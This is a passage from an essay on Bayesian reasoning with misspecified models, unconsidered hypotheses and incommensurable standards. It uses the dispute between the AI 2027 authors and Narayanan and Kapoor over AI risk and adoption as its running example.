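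If the two people merge their lists and give all four rates some positive weight, both will eventually settle on the same wrong rate, 0.5, which loses slightly less per toss than 0.7 does. Nedić, Olshevsky and Uribe (2015), in *Fast Convergence Rates for Distributed Non-Bayesian Learning*, found the same pattern in networks whose members see different private data and repeatedly combine their beliefs with their neighbours'. If no hypothesis on their shared list is true, the network converges on the one that is least wrong about everyone's data taken together. A shared list helps people agree, but their agreement is not evidence that the list was good enough.

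Berk shows that a misspecified reasoner's probabilities need not converge when several hypotheses are equally close to the truth. Suppose a coin is fair, but someone considers only 0.4 and 0.6 as the probability of heads. Each head multiplies the odds on 0.6 by 1.5 and each tail divides them by 1.5, so this person will keep swinging between near-certainty in 0.4 and near-certainty in 0.6 for as long as the tossing continues.

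The four-rate coin also shows that a tiny prior can act much like a prior of zero. Suppose Anna accepts that 0.5 is possible but gives it starting odds of 1 to 1,000 against 0.7, a deficit of 30 decibans. The 0.5 model gains about 0.0106 decibans per toss, so it needs about 2,800 tosses on average to reach even odds. At one toss a month, that is about 235 years. For most of that time, her forecasts would be hard to tell from those of someone who had ruled 0.5 out.

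Luck can make the wait much longer, because the evidence favors the 0.5 model only while the share of heads is below 60.3%. Even if the two models started with equal odds, the 0.5 model would have only about a 72% chance of being ahead after 10,000 tosses. But progress is this slow only because the two models are almost equally wrong. If the coin were actually fair, the 0.5 model would gain 0.38 decibans per toss and make up the same deficit in about 80 tosses. Whether a small prior acts like a prior of zero therefore depends on both its size and how sharply the available evidence separates the models.

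### Slight doubt about what the evidence means

Anna and Ben knew the probability of heads under each model. *Fragility of asymptotic agreement under Bayesian learning* (Acemoglu, Chernozhukov and Yildiz, 2016) examines what happens when people are slightly uncertain about such probabilities.

In the textbook version, the world is in state A or state B, and two people see an endless series of signals, each marked a or b. Both know that a appears 70% of the time in state A and 30% of the time in state B, so they learn the state and agree. If a instead appeared 60% of the time, which neither state should produce in the long run, they would still conclude that the state was A and attribute the mismatch to chance, however long the record. Acemoglu and colleagues find this refusal to question the model unappealing.

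Suppose Ben is nearly sure the signals are right very close to 70% of the time, and Anna is nearly sure they are right very close to 71% of the time. Each leaves a tiny probability for every other frequency, and thinks such a frequency would mean the signals are uninformative. Ben starts with a probability of one third for state A, and Anna with two thirds.

| Long-run share of a signals | Ben's final probability for A | Anna's final probability for A |
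|---|---|---|
| 71% | 1/3 | Nearly 1 |
| 70% | Nearly 1 | 2/3 |
| 60% | 1/3 | 2/3 |

If the signal a appears 71% of the time, Anna becomes nearly certain of A. Ben sees a frequency just outside the narrow range he expected, decides the signals mean nothing, and goes back to his prior. Whatever the frequency, their probabilities end up at least about a third apart. Beforehand, each expects to learn the truth and expects the other to fail. The result holds even if the doubt becomes vanishingly small and the two expected frequencies move closer together, provided the narrow ranges never overlap.

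Acemoglu and colleagues prove that some vanishingly small doubt of this kind exists for every textbook model, but not that every small doubt has this effect. In their main family of cases, the outcome depends on how fast a person's probability falls as frequencies get further from the expected one. Agreement survives if it falls as fast as the tails of a bell curve, but substantial disagreement remains if it falls more slowly, like a power law. Slow decline is natural for someone unsure how reliable their own model is. Acemoglu and colleagues also prove that the two people can nearly agree for a long middle period before they drift apart.

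Neither person in this example rules anything out, so Blackwell and Dubins's condition holds and they come to agree about future signals, but they still disagree about the state that the signals were supposed to reveal. Likewise, two people could learn to forecast next year's benchmark scores equally well and still disagree about whether the scores show that AI research is accelerating itself. Such lasting disagreement can arise without a missing hypothesis or a prior of zero.

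### People who use different variables

The reasoners in Mailath and Samuelson's model leave out variables. Their running example is the stock market, where one analyst studies a company's finances, another studies charts of its past share price, and each ignores what the other studies. Each person knows exactly how often the event occurs for any given values of their own variables, as if they had unlimited data. They announce their probabilities, update on each other's announcements, and repeat this until no one has anything left to learn.

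One example has two yes-or-no variables, with all four combinations equally likely. One person uses only the first variable and the other uses only the second.

| First variable | Second variable | Person using the first | Person using the second | Someone using both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No | No | 50% | 56% | 88% |
| No | Yes | 50% | 50% | 13% |
| Yes | No | 56% | 56% | 25% |
| Yes | Yes | 56% | 50% | 88% |

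Hearing the other's probability doesn't change either person's own. Each can sometimes work out the other's variable from the announcement, but they consider that variable irrelevant because it carries no information about their own. In every row, the best-informed probability lies outside the range of the two announced ones, so no compromise between them would come close to it. In the second row, the two people announce the same probability and are still far off. Both people are wrong because the event depends on how the variables combine, which neither model includes.

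An average of the probabilities given by the camps in the AI debate could be less accurate than it seems if the outcome depends mainly on how institutions and the returns to research interact.

A Bayesian can restate this example in terms of priors. The first person behaves like someone who gives zero probability to the second variable mattering once they know the first variable. Mailath and Samuelson considered describing their reasoners as having different priors but decided against it, because a theory that lets priors differ in any way rules out very little. If people have different models instead, the theory can require them to agree about whatever their models have in common.

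That requirement leads to their more hopeful result, that talking brings people's beliefs together if their models have enough in common. The people need to share a core of variables, but not the same information. Their beliefs also end up close if their models use different variables that give strongly correlated predictions. In a large group, the average belief can come close to the truth if enough members have sufficiently rich models. Those members outnumber the confused ones without persuading them. Describing all this as a difference in priors would be formally correct, but would give no reason to expect a shared core to matter.

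The reasoners in the model never consider adopting a new variable. People in real debates are less rigid, but the assumption has some empirical support. Mailath and Samuelson cite a study of 75 professional forecasters who predicted US inflation for 2007 to 2014. The forecasters appeared to be Bayesians using different models, and they mostly kept their models and their disagreements, though less so in crisis years.

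### One technological change instead of endless tosses

Most of these theorems describe what happens as evidence accumulates without end. Blackwell and Dubins's theorem and Nielsen and Stewart's law also assume that the evidence eventually settles every question of interest. Some evidence about AI comes in a series, such as benchmark scores and adoption surveys. But the transition to very advanced AI, if it happens, will happen once. Acemoglu and colleagues draw the same distinction for economic policy, where the useful question is what a particular policy will do rather than what the next estimate of similar policies will be.

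There is especially little data on the central question in the AI dispute, which is whether outside limits will hold if research accelerates itself. As with Clara's missing arrow, two models can give the same probability to everything that happens before research starts to accelerate itself, and differ only about what society does next. Two people can each give both models a weight well above zero and still get no closer to agreement until that acceleration starts.

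Shalizi's results don't depend on identical repeated trials, and they allow observations to depend on one another in complicated ways, as they surely would during a technological transition. The results still require each model's average performance to stabilize over a long record, and a good past average is only weak evidence that a model will correctly predict a single break from the past.

A long record of data can even do harm. *Markets with Heterogeneous Agents* (Easley, Kolumbus and Tardos, 2025) compares Bayesian investors with investors who adjust to results without assuming any model of the market. A Bayesian with a finite list of models that includes the true one drives the others out of the market, but they drive out a Bayesian whose list omits it. Even with every relevant model on the list, a standard Bayesian can do badly after a single change in the environment, because the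 earlier data have left the newly correct model with almost no weight.

Suppose Ben's coin is fair for 1,000 tosses and then switches to a heads rate of 0.9. Ben has both rates on his list, but the fair tosses make 0.9 so improbable that it takes nearly 1,400 more tosses to become as probable as 0.5. If he had never let the odds on 0.9 fall below 1 to 1,000, it would have taken about 19 tosses. Easley and colleagues propose a similar safeguard, a small adjustment to Bayes' rule that stops any model from losing all its weight. Someone who has watched many technologies spread slowly may need the same kind of safeguard. A Bayesian could get much the same protection by adding "the coin may change" to the list, but only if they think of that possibility first.

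Other results apply directly to a one-off event because they don't depend on a long run. Nielsen and Stewart describe two people, one who gives a claim G a probability of 10% and one who gives it 90%. Both agree that a coin is fair and unrelated to G, so both give a 50% probability that G and heads are either both true or both false. After the coin lands heads, the first person changes that answer to 10% and the second to 90%. A single shared observation has turned their agreement on this question into extreme disagreement, even though neither gave anything a probability of zero.

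The limit theorems also do not show that people will disagree within any particular period. Acemoglu and colleagues' theorem about the middle period allows people who will eventually disagree to agree for a long time first. A single event can also be as strong evidence as thousands of tosses. If one model gives an event a 50% chance and another gives it 0.05%, seeing it happen multiplies the odds in favor of the first model by 1,000, the same factor that took Anna 2,800 tosses to make up.

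For the AI dispute, it therefore matters whether anyone's prior really is zero. Narayanan and Kapoor's prior that self-accelerating research would overcome the outside limits is not zero, given their concession about recursive self-improvement. The sceptics in the 2023 study were not at zero either. Their median probability of an existential catastrophe was 0.12%, which is 29 decibans below even odds, almost the same deficit as Anna's. Five independent findings as strong as the shutdown finding would raise it to even odds. If each piece of evidence had only the likelihood ratio of 1.4 that Anna saw in the first doubling of AI progress, it would take about twenty.

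## Hypotheses a reasoner has never considered

The sceptics in the 2023 study could give catastrophe a low probability because they had thought about it. Nobody can assign a probability to a hypothesis that has never occurred to them. Someone unaware of a hypothesis makes the same forecasts as if they had given it a prior of zero, but anyone who suspects that their list of hypotheses is incomplete has a reason not to forecast as if it were complete.

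### Why "not H" often has no likelihood

Anna and Ben could work out how likely a doubling was under "no explosion" because the example allowed only two models without an explosion. In a real argument, "not H" also covers hypotheses nobody has thought of, so it is at least partly a catch-all.

In a discussion published in 1962 and reprinted as *The “catch-all” factor* (2015), the statistician G. A. Barnard objected to Savage that probabilities add up to one only if they cover every possibility. Barnard thought that nobody can ever list every hypothesis that might explain a set of data. In *Scientific Inference* (1970), the philosopher Abner Shimony suggested that open-minded reasoners should add a catch-all hypothesis, covering everything not on their list, but give it no numerical prior.

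Wenmackers and Romeijn (2016), in *New Theory about Old Evidence*, agree with Shimony that people have no basis for choosing the catch-all's prior, and argue that they have none for its likelihood either. People can choose a prior for a stated hypothesis by comparing its theory with others, and can get its likelihood from the theory's predictions, but the catch-all has no theory behind it.

Ruhmkorff gives an example from astronomy in *Unconceived alternatives and the cathedral problem*. If the Earth's motion fully explains the Sun's apparent motion, nearby stars should seem to shift position as the Earth moves. If that hypothesis is false, the stars may or may not seem to shift. They would not if the Earth stood still, but they would if the Earth and the Sun both moved. The negation of the hypothesis therefore makes no prediction until someone specifies which alternative they mean.

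### How much the unexplored part matters

Suppose a finding E has a 50% chance if H is true. A stated rival model, which gives E a 10% chance, accounts for 60% of the probability of "not H". The other 40% is unexplored. If x is the unknown likelihood of E in the unexplored part, then:

P(E given not-H) = 0.6 × 0.1 + 0.4 × x

Since x can be anything from 0 to 1, the result can range from 0.06 to 0.46, and the likelihood ratio in favour of H from 8.3 down to 1.1. Someone who gave H a 10% probability beforehand could end up anywhere from 11% to 48%.

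The 40% is itself a guess, and the range depends heavily on it.

| Unexplored share of "not H" | Lowest likelihood ratio | Highest likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 2.6 | 5.6 |
| 40% | 1.1 | 8.3 |
| 70% | 0.7 | 17 |

Once the unexplored share exceeds about 44%, the finding might even count against H.

More evidence of the same kind makes the problem worse. After five such findings, independent under both H and the stated rival, the ratio could be anywhere from 0.08 to about 5,200. The findings have nearly eliminated the stated rival, but an unexplored hypothesis might have predicted all five. The comparison between H and the stated rival remains definite, because each finding multiplies the odds of H against that rival by five.

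The extremes are unlikely. For x to be 1, every unexplored hypothesis would have to make E certain. Someone who puts x between 0.1 and 0.5 gets a likelihood ratio between 1.9 and 5, which is often precise enough to be useful. But they need a reason for those limits that applies to hypotheses nobody has described.

### Do good alternatives usually exist?

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Underdetermination of Scientific Theory* explains how the philosopher Kyle Stanford argues from the history of science that unexplored hypotheses are good too often to ignore. In mechanics, Aristotle's theory gave way to Descartes's, then Newton's, then today's. The evidence available in each period also supported the later theories, but nobody had thought of them yet. Kyle Stanford finds the same pattern in almost every field of science and infers that our best theories probably have rivals that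 we haven't conceived and that fit the current evidence equally well.

In that case, Ruhmkorff points out that the catch-all should be about as probable as the best available theory. Even if evidence eliminated every other theory on the list, the best one might still be no more than about 50% probable.

Philip Kitcher and others reply that they would wait for an actual rival, and not give up confidence in a theory merely because an equally good one might exist. Kyle Stanford accepts that scientists don't yet have such a rival, but thinks history makes it likely that one exists.

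Ruhmkorff argues that this history shows only that people often miss good alternatives when they exist, not that they always exist. Ruhmkorff also finds it hard to say which fields the argument applies to, since people can't easily tell if they are bad at judging when they have run out of alternatives. If theories stay stable for centuries despite vigorous attempts to replace them, that might eventually show that few alternatives remain. Until then, Ruhmkorff tentatively concludes, scientists may reasonably differ in how confident they are in their best theories.

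Kyle Stanford's argument concerns fundamental scientific theories, but Rowbottom's *Extending the Argument from Unconceived Alternatives* develops versions for models and predictions, which are closer to what the AI dispute is about. *The No Alternatives Argument* (Dawid, Hartmann and Sprenger, 2013) examines when a failure to find alternatives supports a theory. A short search gives little support, and AI 2027 and Narayanan and Kapoor's essay both date from April 2025. That is a good reason to take seriously the possibility of hypotheses about AI that no one has considered, whether or not Stanford's argument succeeds in physics.

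### Making room for a newcomer

Bayes' rule has no step for adding a new hypothesis when someone describes one. Karni and Vierø (2013), in *Reverse Bayesianism*, propose reducing the probabilities of the old hypotheses by the same proportion to make room for the new one, so that their relative odds stay the same.

For example, a reader of METR's report might consider two explanations for the faster progress at Anthropic, giving 70% to AI being the main cause and 30% to hiring. They then read nostalgebraist's suggestion that a training method reached Anthropic later than OpenAI, and give it 20%. The first two explanations share the remaining 80% in the same 7 to 3 ratio as before, so AI falls to 56% (0.8 × 0.7) and hiring to 24% (0.8 × 0.3).

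The name "Reverse Bayesianism" makes sense if we run the example backwards. If the reader later learns that the training method was not responsible, Bayes' rule removes that hypothesis's 20% and returns the other two to 70% and 30%.

The rule does not determine the 20% assigned to the new hypothesis. Karni and Vierø reply that ordinary Bayesian theory doesn't determine people's priors either. This is a fair defence, but it means that two people can both follow the rule and still disagree about how seriously to take a new idea. Karni, Valenzuela-Stookey and Vierø (2020) extend the approach to discoveries that also rule out some of the old possibilities.

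### Where the new probability should come from

Mahtani's *Awareness growth and dispositional attitudes* (2021) describes two problem cases for a more general version of the rule. In the first, you are staying in a flat with Bob, who is a tenant, and his landlord. You hear singing in the shower and give each of them a 50% chance of being the singer. Then you realize there might be another tenant. Bob and the landlord should stay equally probable, so the probability that the singer is a tenant rises above 50%.

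In the second case, someone is about to toss a fair coin, and you believe that the tails side always shows a lion. You then learn that some coins show Stonehenge instead. Your probability for tails should stay at 50%, and the probability you now give to Stonehenge should come only from what you had given to the lion.

In both cases, one of two outcomes has been newly divided, but the cases call for opposite revisions. A rule that uses only the earlier probabilities therefore cannot get both right. The reader of METR's report faces the same choice of whether to treat the new explanation like the other tenant or like the other design on the coin.

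| | Before | Revised as in the flat | Revised as with the coin |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI did most of the work | 70% | 56% | 70% |
| Hiring | 30% | 24% | 10% |
| A new training method | Not considered | 20% | 20% |
| Anything other than AI | 30% | 44% | 30% |

Which column is correct depends on how the reader arrived at the 30%. If they had compared AI with hiring on their merits, the odds between those two should stay the same. If they had estimated AI's share directly and assumed that hiring explained the rest, AI should stay at 70%.

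Someone who estimated a 5% chance of catastrophe by adding up the routes they knew about should raise that estimate when they hear of a plausible new route. Someone else who reached 5% from the historical record of how rarely societies collapse may only need to divide the same 5% among more routes. The two can therefore respond very differently to a new scenario, even if they find it equally plausible.

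Mahtani's explanation is that people already have attitudes towards possibilities they have never consciously considered. For example, you would be mildly surprised to find another tenant in a communal building you were visiting for the first time, but astonished to find one in a small flat you had known for years. Roussos (2024), in *Awareness revision and belief extension*, proposes splitting the revision into two stages. People first work out how the new possibility changes the set of possibilities, then assign probabilities.

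A new hypothesis can also change the odds between two old ones. In an example from Steele and Stefánsson's *Belief Revision for Growing Awareness*, your partner claims to be working late, but you see her entering your best friend's house. You conclude that they are having an affair. Another friend then suggests that they may be planning your surprise party. This lowers the odds that they are having an affair rather than just being warm friends, because planning a party would innocently explain what you saw.

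A defender of the rule could say that you first become aware of the party, without changing the old odds, and then learn something from it. Steele and Stefánsson call this artificial because nothing separate happens in the second step. They accept that the rule may work in the restricted settings its supporters use, where new hypotheses are rivals to the old ones, and deny only that rationality always requires it.

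### Judging a newcomer by old evidence

Wenmackers and Romeijn illustrate their approach, open-minded Bayesianism, with a food inspector who tests five dishes in a restaurant for salmonella. The inspector assumes that each dish has a 1% chance of infection if the kitchen follows the rules and 20% if it doesn't. All five tests are positive. If a good and a bad kitchen started out equally probable, a bad one is now more than three million times as probable as a good one, so the inspector should be almost certain that the kitchen is bad.

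But even a bad kitchen would produce five infected dishes only once in 3,125 visits. The inspector now wonders whether the test strips were contaminated, which would have made all five positives certain. If contamination and a bad kitchen had the same prior, contamination is 3,125 times as probable after the tests. Even if its prior were 1,000 times smaller, it would now be about three times as probable as a bad kitchen.

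Most of the time, the open-minded Bayesian reasons as if one of the listed hypotheses were true and ignores the catch-all, the hypothesis that none of them is. When a new hypothesis appears, the Bayesian takes it out of the catch-all, gives it a prior in retrospect, works out how well it predicted the old evidence, and adjusts the probabilities of the others. The catch-all's own prior and likelihood are never given numerical values. Every probability is therefore conditional on one of the listed hypotheses being true, and the Bayesian has no estimate of how probable that is.

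Judging new hypotheses by old evidence also has a risk, since people can invent a hypothesis to fit whatever has already happened. *On the truth-convergence of open-minded Bayesianism* (Sterkenburg and de Heide, 2021) shows that this approach loses the usual Bayesian guarantee of eventually converging on the true hypothesis. An endless series of false hypotheses, each tailored to the existing data, could keep someone from ever settling on the true one. The paper's fix is to give new hypotheses no credit for old evidence. That seems too strict for the food inspector, who has good reason to suspect the strips before testing another dish, but it would be sensible when an explanation of AI progress appears only after the news it explains. Nostalgebraist's suggestion can earn credit even under the strict rule, because it also predicts that the pace at Anthropic will now stay roughly steady.

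Not everyone agrees that Bayesians need a new rule. In *The Nature of Awareness Growth*, de Canson defends catch-all hypotheses and argues that the standard theory handles new hypotheses well. On this view, becoming aware of a hypothesis means learning to distinguish possibilities that one had lumped together.

### Does unawareness explain the AI dispute?

Unconsidered hypotheses explain little of the dispute between the best-known participants. In their published arguments, each side describes the other's model well enough to argue with it.

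The 2023 study is also evidence against this explanation. If the sceptics had thought catastrophe unlikely because they had not heard how it could happen, weeks of reading and discussion should have closed much of the gap, but the two groups still ended far apart. People who have heard a hypothesis and still find it improbable differ from its supporters in some other way, such as their priors or how they read the evidence.

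Unawareness may matter more among experts who have not followed the debate, since surveys suggest that many do not know some of the basic concepts of AI safety. Such an expert's low estimate of the risk may be little evidence of how they would judge the arguments. This is easy to test by describing the missing hypothesis to them. If their estimate changes a lot, unawareness was probably part of the reason it was low.

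Both camps may also have missed the same possibilities. The four cells built from the questions about research and outside limits are logically complete, but a complete list can still be too coarse to test. Ruhmkorff gives the example of human origins, where researchers could once sort theories by whether humans evolved in Africa, elsewhere, both or neither. Genetic data then led them to a range of theories about how much ancient populations had interbred, and the original list was no longer much use. A future that nobody has described will also fall into one of the four cells, but that doesn't tell us what to expect as it approaches.

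Evidence against one camp is therefore not automatically evidence that the other is right. The physicist Pierre Duhem argued that disproving the theory that light is a stream of particles would not prove that it is a wave, because it might be something else. Likewise, if institutions changed much faster than Narayanan and Kapoor expect, the scenario in AI 2027 would become more probable relative to their thesis, but so might models that nobody has written down.

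If both sides have overlooked the same hypotheses, that alone can't explain why they disagree, but they may make different assumptions about what they have overlooked. Suppose, for illustration, that Anna and Ben both think there is a 50% chance that one of the models they can describe is true, and a 10% chance of catastrophe if so. If none of those models is true, Ben puts the chance of catastrophe at 1%, because people usually find a way to cope with the unexpected, while Anna puts it at 40%, because very powerful AI leaves little room for mistakes. Ben's overall probability of catastrophe is then 5.5% and Anna's is 25%. They agree about every model either of them can describe, so evidence that only helps them choose among those models will not remove the source of their disagreement.

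## When the two sides use different words and standards of evidence

Describing a missing hypothesis to someone helps only if they can understand the description. Thomas Kuhn, a historian and philosopher of science, thought that scientists on opposite sides of a revolution often struggle to understand each other. He called their theories "incommensurable", and people who describe the two views of AI as rival worldviews usually have something similar in mind. But "incommensurable" can mean at least three things, and some fit the AI debate better than others.

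### Terms, standards and categories

In *The Structure of Scientific Revolutions* (1962), Kuhn pointed out that Newton and Einstein both wrote about "mass", but Newton's mass is always conserved and Einstein's can turn into energy. A statement about mass in one theory may therefore have no exact translation in the other.

In *Objectivity, Value Judgment, and Theory Choice*, Kuhn lists five standards by which scientists judge a theory: accuracy, consistency, scope, simplicity and fruitfulness in leading to new findings. He thinks both sides in a scientific dispute share these standards, but that the standards are imprecise and often conflict. The oxygen theory of combustion accounted for the weights of substances in chemical reactions. The older phlogiston theory did not, but it explained why metals resemble one another much more than their ores do. A chemist who wanted the more accurate theory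 had to decide whether the weights or the resemblance mattered more.

Simplicity was no easier to apply as a standard. Calculating where a planet would be on a given night took about as much work in Copernicus's Sun-centred system as in Ptolemy's. But to explain the rough pattern of the planets' movements, Copernicus needed one circle per planet and Ptolemy needed two.

The last claim is about classification. In *Incommensurability and Evidence*, Buchwald recounts that in the late 1960s Kuhn began to argue that two theories are incommensurable if they sort things into incompatible categories. Before Copernicus, for example, astronomers counted the Sun and the Moon as planets but not the Earth. Kuhn spent decades trying to extend this idea to sciences such as physics, where categories are less prominent, but never found a solution that fully satisfied him.

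Each of these claims would cause a different problem for a Bayesian calculation. If the key terms do not translate, the two sides have no shared hypothesis. If they classify observations differently, they may have no shared evidence. If they only rank standards differently, they can share hypotheses and evidence and still assign different probabilities.

### The Bayesian replies

Kuhn asked whether all rational scientists use the same rule to choose between theories. In *Rationality and Objectivity in Science* (1990), Salmon answers that they could all use Bayes' rule but put different numbers into it. He counts simplicity, consistency with accepted theories, and the ability to unify many facts (part of what Kuhn meant by fruitfulness) as reasons for a higher prior. He leaves scope out of the calculation and treats it as a separate merit, because covering more ground does not make a theory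 more probable.

Salmon also has a method for likelihoods that nobody can state. The best astronomers of the 16th century could not see the shift in the positions of nearby stars that the Earth's motion should produce. Copernicus's supporters could say that the stars were too far away for the shift to be visible, but this required distances that most people found incredible. Suppose an astronomer gave such distances a 5% probability. The likelihood of seeing no shift if the Earth moves is then also 5%, compared with 100% if it stands still. The two sides are now arguing about how far away the stars are, a question both could understand even though nobody could measure the distance until the 19th century.

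Salmon calls such an added assumption a "plausible scenario". It replaces an unknown likelihood with a prior that people can at least argue about. But he admits that he has not addressed incommensurability, and that he assumed without argument that both sides have the same background knowledge. His reply therefore addresses differences in standards but not the problems of translation and classification.

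Even on standards, the reply works only if people are willing to assign probabilities. *Objectivity, ambiguity and theory choice* discusses the philosopher Samir Okasha's argument, which applies Kenneth Arrow's theorem about voting to Kuhn's criteria, and responds to the wider worry that no acceptable rule can turn the criteria's rankings of theories into a single verdict. Suppose accuracy ranks three theories in the order A, B, C, simplicity ranks them B, C, A, and scope ranks them C, A, B. Two of the three criteria favour A over B, two favour B over C, and two favour C over A, so a majority vote among the criteria produces a circular ranking. Probabilities avoid this because they also express how much better one theory is than another.

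John Earman responded to more of Kuhn's argument in *Bayes or Bust?* (1992). He held that physicists on both sides of a revolution can usually agree on simple observations, such as where a pointer stands on a dial, and that a broader vocabulary can often express both theories. He conceded that a revolution may change which possibilities people consider, and that they must then use plausibility arguments to redistribute their probabilities, much as Kuhn said. The broader vocabulary may also be one that later philosophers construct and nobody in the original dispute had.

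### Does "superintelligence" translate?

The word "superintelligence" is the best candidate for a failure of translation. Narayanan and Kapoor call it "incoherent as usually conceptualized". They object that nobody has a good definition of intelligence for comparing species, let alone a single scale for measuring it. They also think the question should be about power, meaning the ability to change one's environment, rather than intelligence. In their view, power is what matters for society, and people have gained most of theirs through technology.

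The AI Futures Project replies with a 2017 parody, *On the Impossibility of Super-Sized Machines*, which uses the same kind of argument to argue that no machine can be larger than a human. Size has no single measure either, and it is unclear whether a very long, thin snake is larger than a person, but a jumbo jet is. Likewise, there may be no answer to whether Mozart was smarter than Einstein, but Mozart was certainly smarter than a tree shrew.

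This answers the charge of incoherence well, since a vague word can still have clear cases, but it answers the point about power less well. Even if we know that an AI system is far more intelligent than an unaided person, we cannot infer from that how much more it could do than a large organisation whose members have their own AI tools.

People can also test rival views without agreeing on a definition. *Philosophical or Empirical Incommensurability of Frequentist Versus Bayesian Thinking* argues that although frequentists and Bayesians mean different things by "probability", their approaches can still be compared empirically.

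In *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology* (Kapoor, Narayanan and colleagues, 2025), a joint statement, the two teams replace the disputed words with a term they can both use, "strong AGI" (artificial general intelligence). They explain it as "humans in the cloud", meaning AI systems that can learn, adapt, work independently and coordinate at least as well as the best humans, while being faster and cheaper. With this definition, Narayanan and Kapoor could say what would prove them wrong. If someone develops and deploys strong AGI within the next decade, they say, the normal technology view will have failed or stopped being useful.

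Narayanan and Kapoor still regard any kind of AGI as a joint property of a system and its environment, so they doubt that a company could build it in a laboratory. They have also argued that people might not be able to tell, even in hindsight, whether someone had built AGI. The two teams could therefore agree that strong AGI would settle their dispute but disagree about whether it had arrived.

### How close trained humans are to the limit

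Narayanan and Kapoor give a different example of people talking past each other. In April 2025, they predicted that AI would not meaningfully outperform trained humans at forecasting geopolitical events such as elections, especially humans working in teams with simple automated tools. They made the same prediction about persuading people to act against their own interests. They reasoned that such events are partly random, so some error is "irreducible", and that trained humans are already close to that limit.

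Scott Alexander and his colleagues at the AI Futures Project answered that they saw no reason to put the limit at the human level, or even to think the human level was fixed. In 1980, people would have named professional pundits as the best forecasters. The psychologist Philip Tetlock then identified "superforecasters" who did better, and teams of superforecasters and better ways of combining their forecasts came later. Alexander's team added that humans evolved on the African savanna, where nothing selected for the greatest possible skill at forecasting contests.

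In AI as Normal Technology, Narayanan and Kapoor wrote that they had read this several times and could not work out where the two sides agreed. They took the savanna passage to mean that Alexander saw human ability as biological. Their argument depends on rejecting this, because they think mastery of tools, including AI, is what makes humans special. But most of Alexander's examples are also about better methods and tools, so the two sides' ideas of human ability are closer than the exchange suggests.

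The disagreement is easier to see if we replace "human ability" with a score. The Brier score is the squared difference between a forecast and the outcome (1 if the event happens, 0 if it does not), averaged over many questions, so lower is better. If the best possible forecast from the available information is p, the lowest average score anyone can expect is:

irreducible error = p × (1 − p)

When the available information supports an 80% forecast, the irreducible error is 0.16. If better polling supports a 90% forecast, the error falls to 0.09. Narayanan and Kapoor agree that irreducible error depends on the data. The two sides disagree, without mentioning biology, about how close trained teams come to this minimum. Narayanan and Kapoor claim that the teams score only slightly worse, while Alexander's team sees no reason to assume that the gap is small.

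Nobody can observe the minimum directly, but a tournament can reveal part of the gap. Suppose AI systems and trained human teams forecast the same few hundred elections and conflicts, and both sides agree in advance that a difference of 0.02 is meaningful. Alexander's team thinks forecasting is one of the likelier areas for humans to be near the limit, so suppose, for illustration, that they give AI only a 30% chance of winning by that much, while Narayanan and Kapoor give it 5%. An AI win by that much would favour Alexander's team with a likelihood ratio of 6, and any other result would favour Narayanan and Kapoor with a ratio of about 1.4. The second result would be weaker evidence because both humans and the AI systems might be far from the limit.

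The tournament leaves out some of what the original argument was about. An AI system that could not beat people at forecasting elections might still be able to automate AI research, so the result would be weak evidence about an intelligence explosion. The two sides would also have to decide which tools the humans could use. If the teams could consult the best AI systems, their scores would improve whenever AI did, and the tournament would measure whether people add anything to AI forecasts.

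Still, critics of Narayanan and Kapoor understand the prediction well enough to reject it. *AI is not normal technology*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, treats the claims about forecasting and persuasion as predictions that evidence can disprove.

### Scenarios and probabilities

The two sides disagree more persistently about what evidence is worth producing. Narayanan and Kapoor refuse to describe the world of 2035, which the AI 2027 team considers a defect in their position.

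Narayanan and Kapoor are willing to make some predictions. When the AI 2027 team asked them about 2027, they said it would look much like 2025. They object to going further because institutions and political choices could lead to radically different futures, including the one in AI 2027. They compare the present to the start of the Industrial Revolution, when people could usefully have thought about an industrial world but could not have predicted computers.

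In 2021 Daniel Kokotajlo, later one of the AI 2027 team, wrote a scenario called *What 2026 looks like*. Narayanan and Kapoor consider its technical predictions "eerily accurate" but say that its predictions about society were mostly wrong even in direction, which Kokotajlo conceded in a discussion with one of them. Both sides accept this record as evidence of how much scenarios are worth. It supports both Narayanan and Kapoor's caution about predicting society and the AI 2027 team's confidence in forecasting the technology.

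A Bayesian could treat the refusal to describe 2035 as a very spread-out forecast. Suppose one person gives a 5% probability to each of twenty different pictures of 2035, while another gives 40% to one picture and divides the rest equally. If that picture comes true, the likelihood ratio is 8 in favour of the second person. If one of the other pictures comes true, the ratio is about 1.6 in favour of the first. Two views can therefore be compared even when one is vague, although the vague view can gain only a little each time the precise one fails.

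Narayanan and Kapoor would object to the 5%. They think a well-founded probability comes either from a set of similar past events, as in car insurance, or from a precise model, as in poker. AI catastrophe has neither, in their view, so estimates of its probability are personal judgements that should not guide policy. They also call AI catastrophe a "speculative" risk, meaning that the true risk might be zero and that research could show whether it is. Their example is an asteroid that astronomers in early 2025 gave about a 2% chance of hitting the Earth in 2032, before further measurements resolved the question. They do not count nuclear war as speculative, because they think more observation is unlikely to resolve the uncertainty.

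The AI Futures Project thinks AI is harder to forecast than nuclear war, but only by degree. Forecasters also disagree about nuclear war. On the forecasting site Metaculus, a quarter of forecasters put the chance of nuclear war before 2050 at 16% or less, and a quarter put it at 40% or more. Two groups of skilled forecasters once differed by a factor of ten over the yearly risk of dying in a nuclear war. The project adds that Narayanan and Kapoor worry about AI eroding trust in society without a precise model of that either.

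This last criticism assumes that Narayanan and Kapoor care about applying their standards consistently, and they presumably do. The dispute resembles the one between Kuhn's chemists, who shared the same criteria but weighted them differently. The AI 2027 team puts more weight on definite predictions, and Narayanan and Kapoor put more on agreement with the history of technology. But Salmon's solution is less useful here than it was for the chemists, because he would ask both sides to express their standards as probabilities, and they also disagree about whether probabilities of this kind deserve any weight.

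### Sorting the same facts

Narayanan and Kapoor reviewed about 50 uses of software that makes decisions about people by predicting what they will do, such as commit a crime or make an insurance claim. Most of it relied on statistical methods that were decades old. They concluded that AI spreads slowly wherever mistakes have serious consequences. The AI Futures Project replied with a study in which 76% of doctors used ChatGPT to help with clinical decisions. Mistakes in medicine also have serious consequences, and most of these doctors had not waited for their hospitals to adopt AI tools.

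Both sides can accept both findings. They differ over whether a doctor who checks a treatment plan with a chatbot belongs in the same category as a hospital that installs a prediction tool. This difference in classification is real, but researchers can get around it by describing what happens in more detail. They could count how many doctors consult a chatbot, how often the answer changes the treatment, and how many hospitals let software act without a doctor's approval. Both sides could accept those counts without agreeing on what "adoption" means, just as an astronomer could record where a light appeared in the sky without deciding whether it was a planet.

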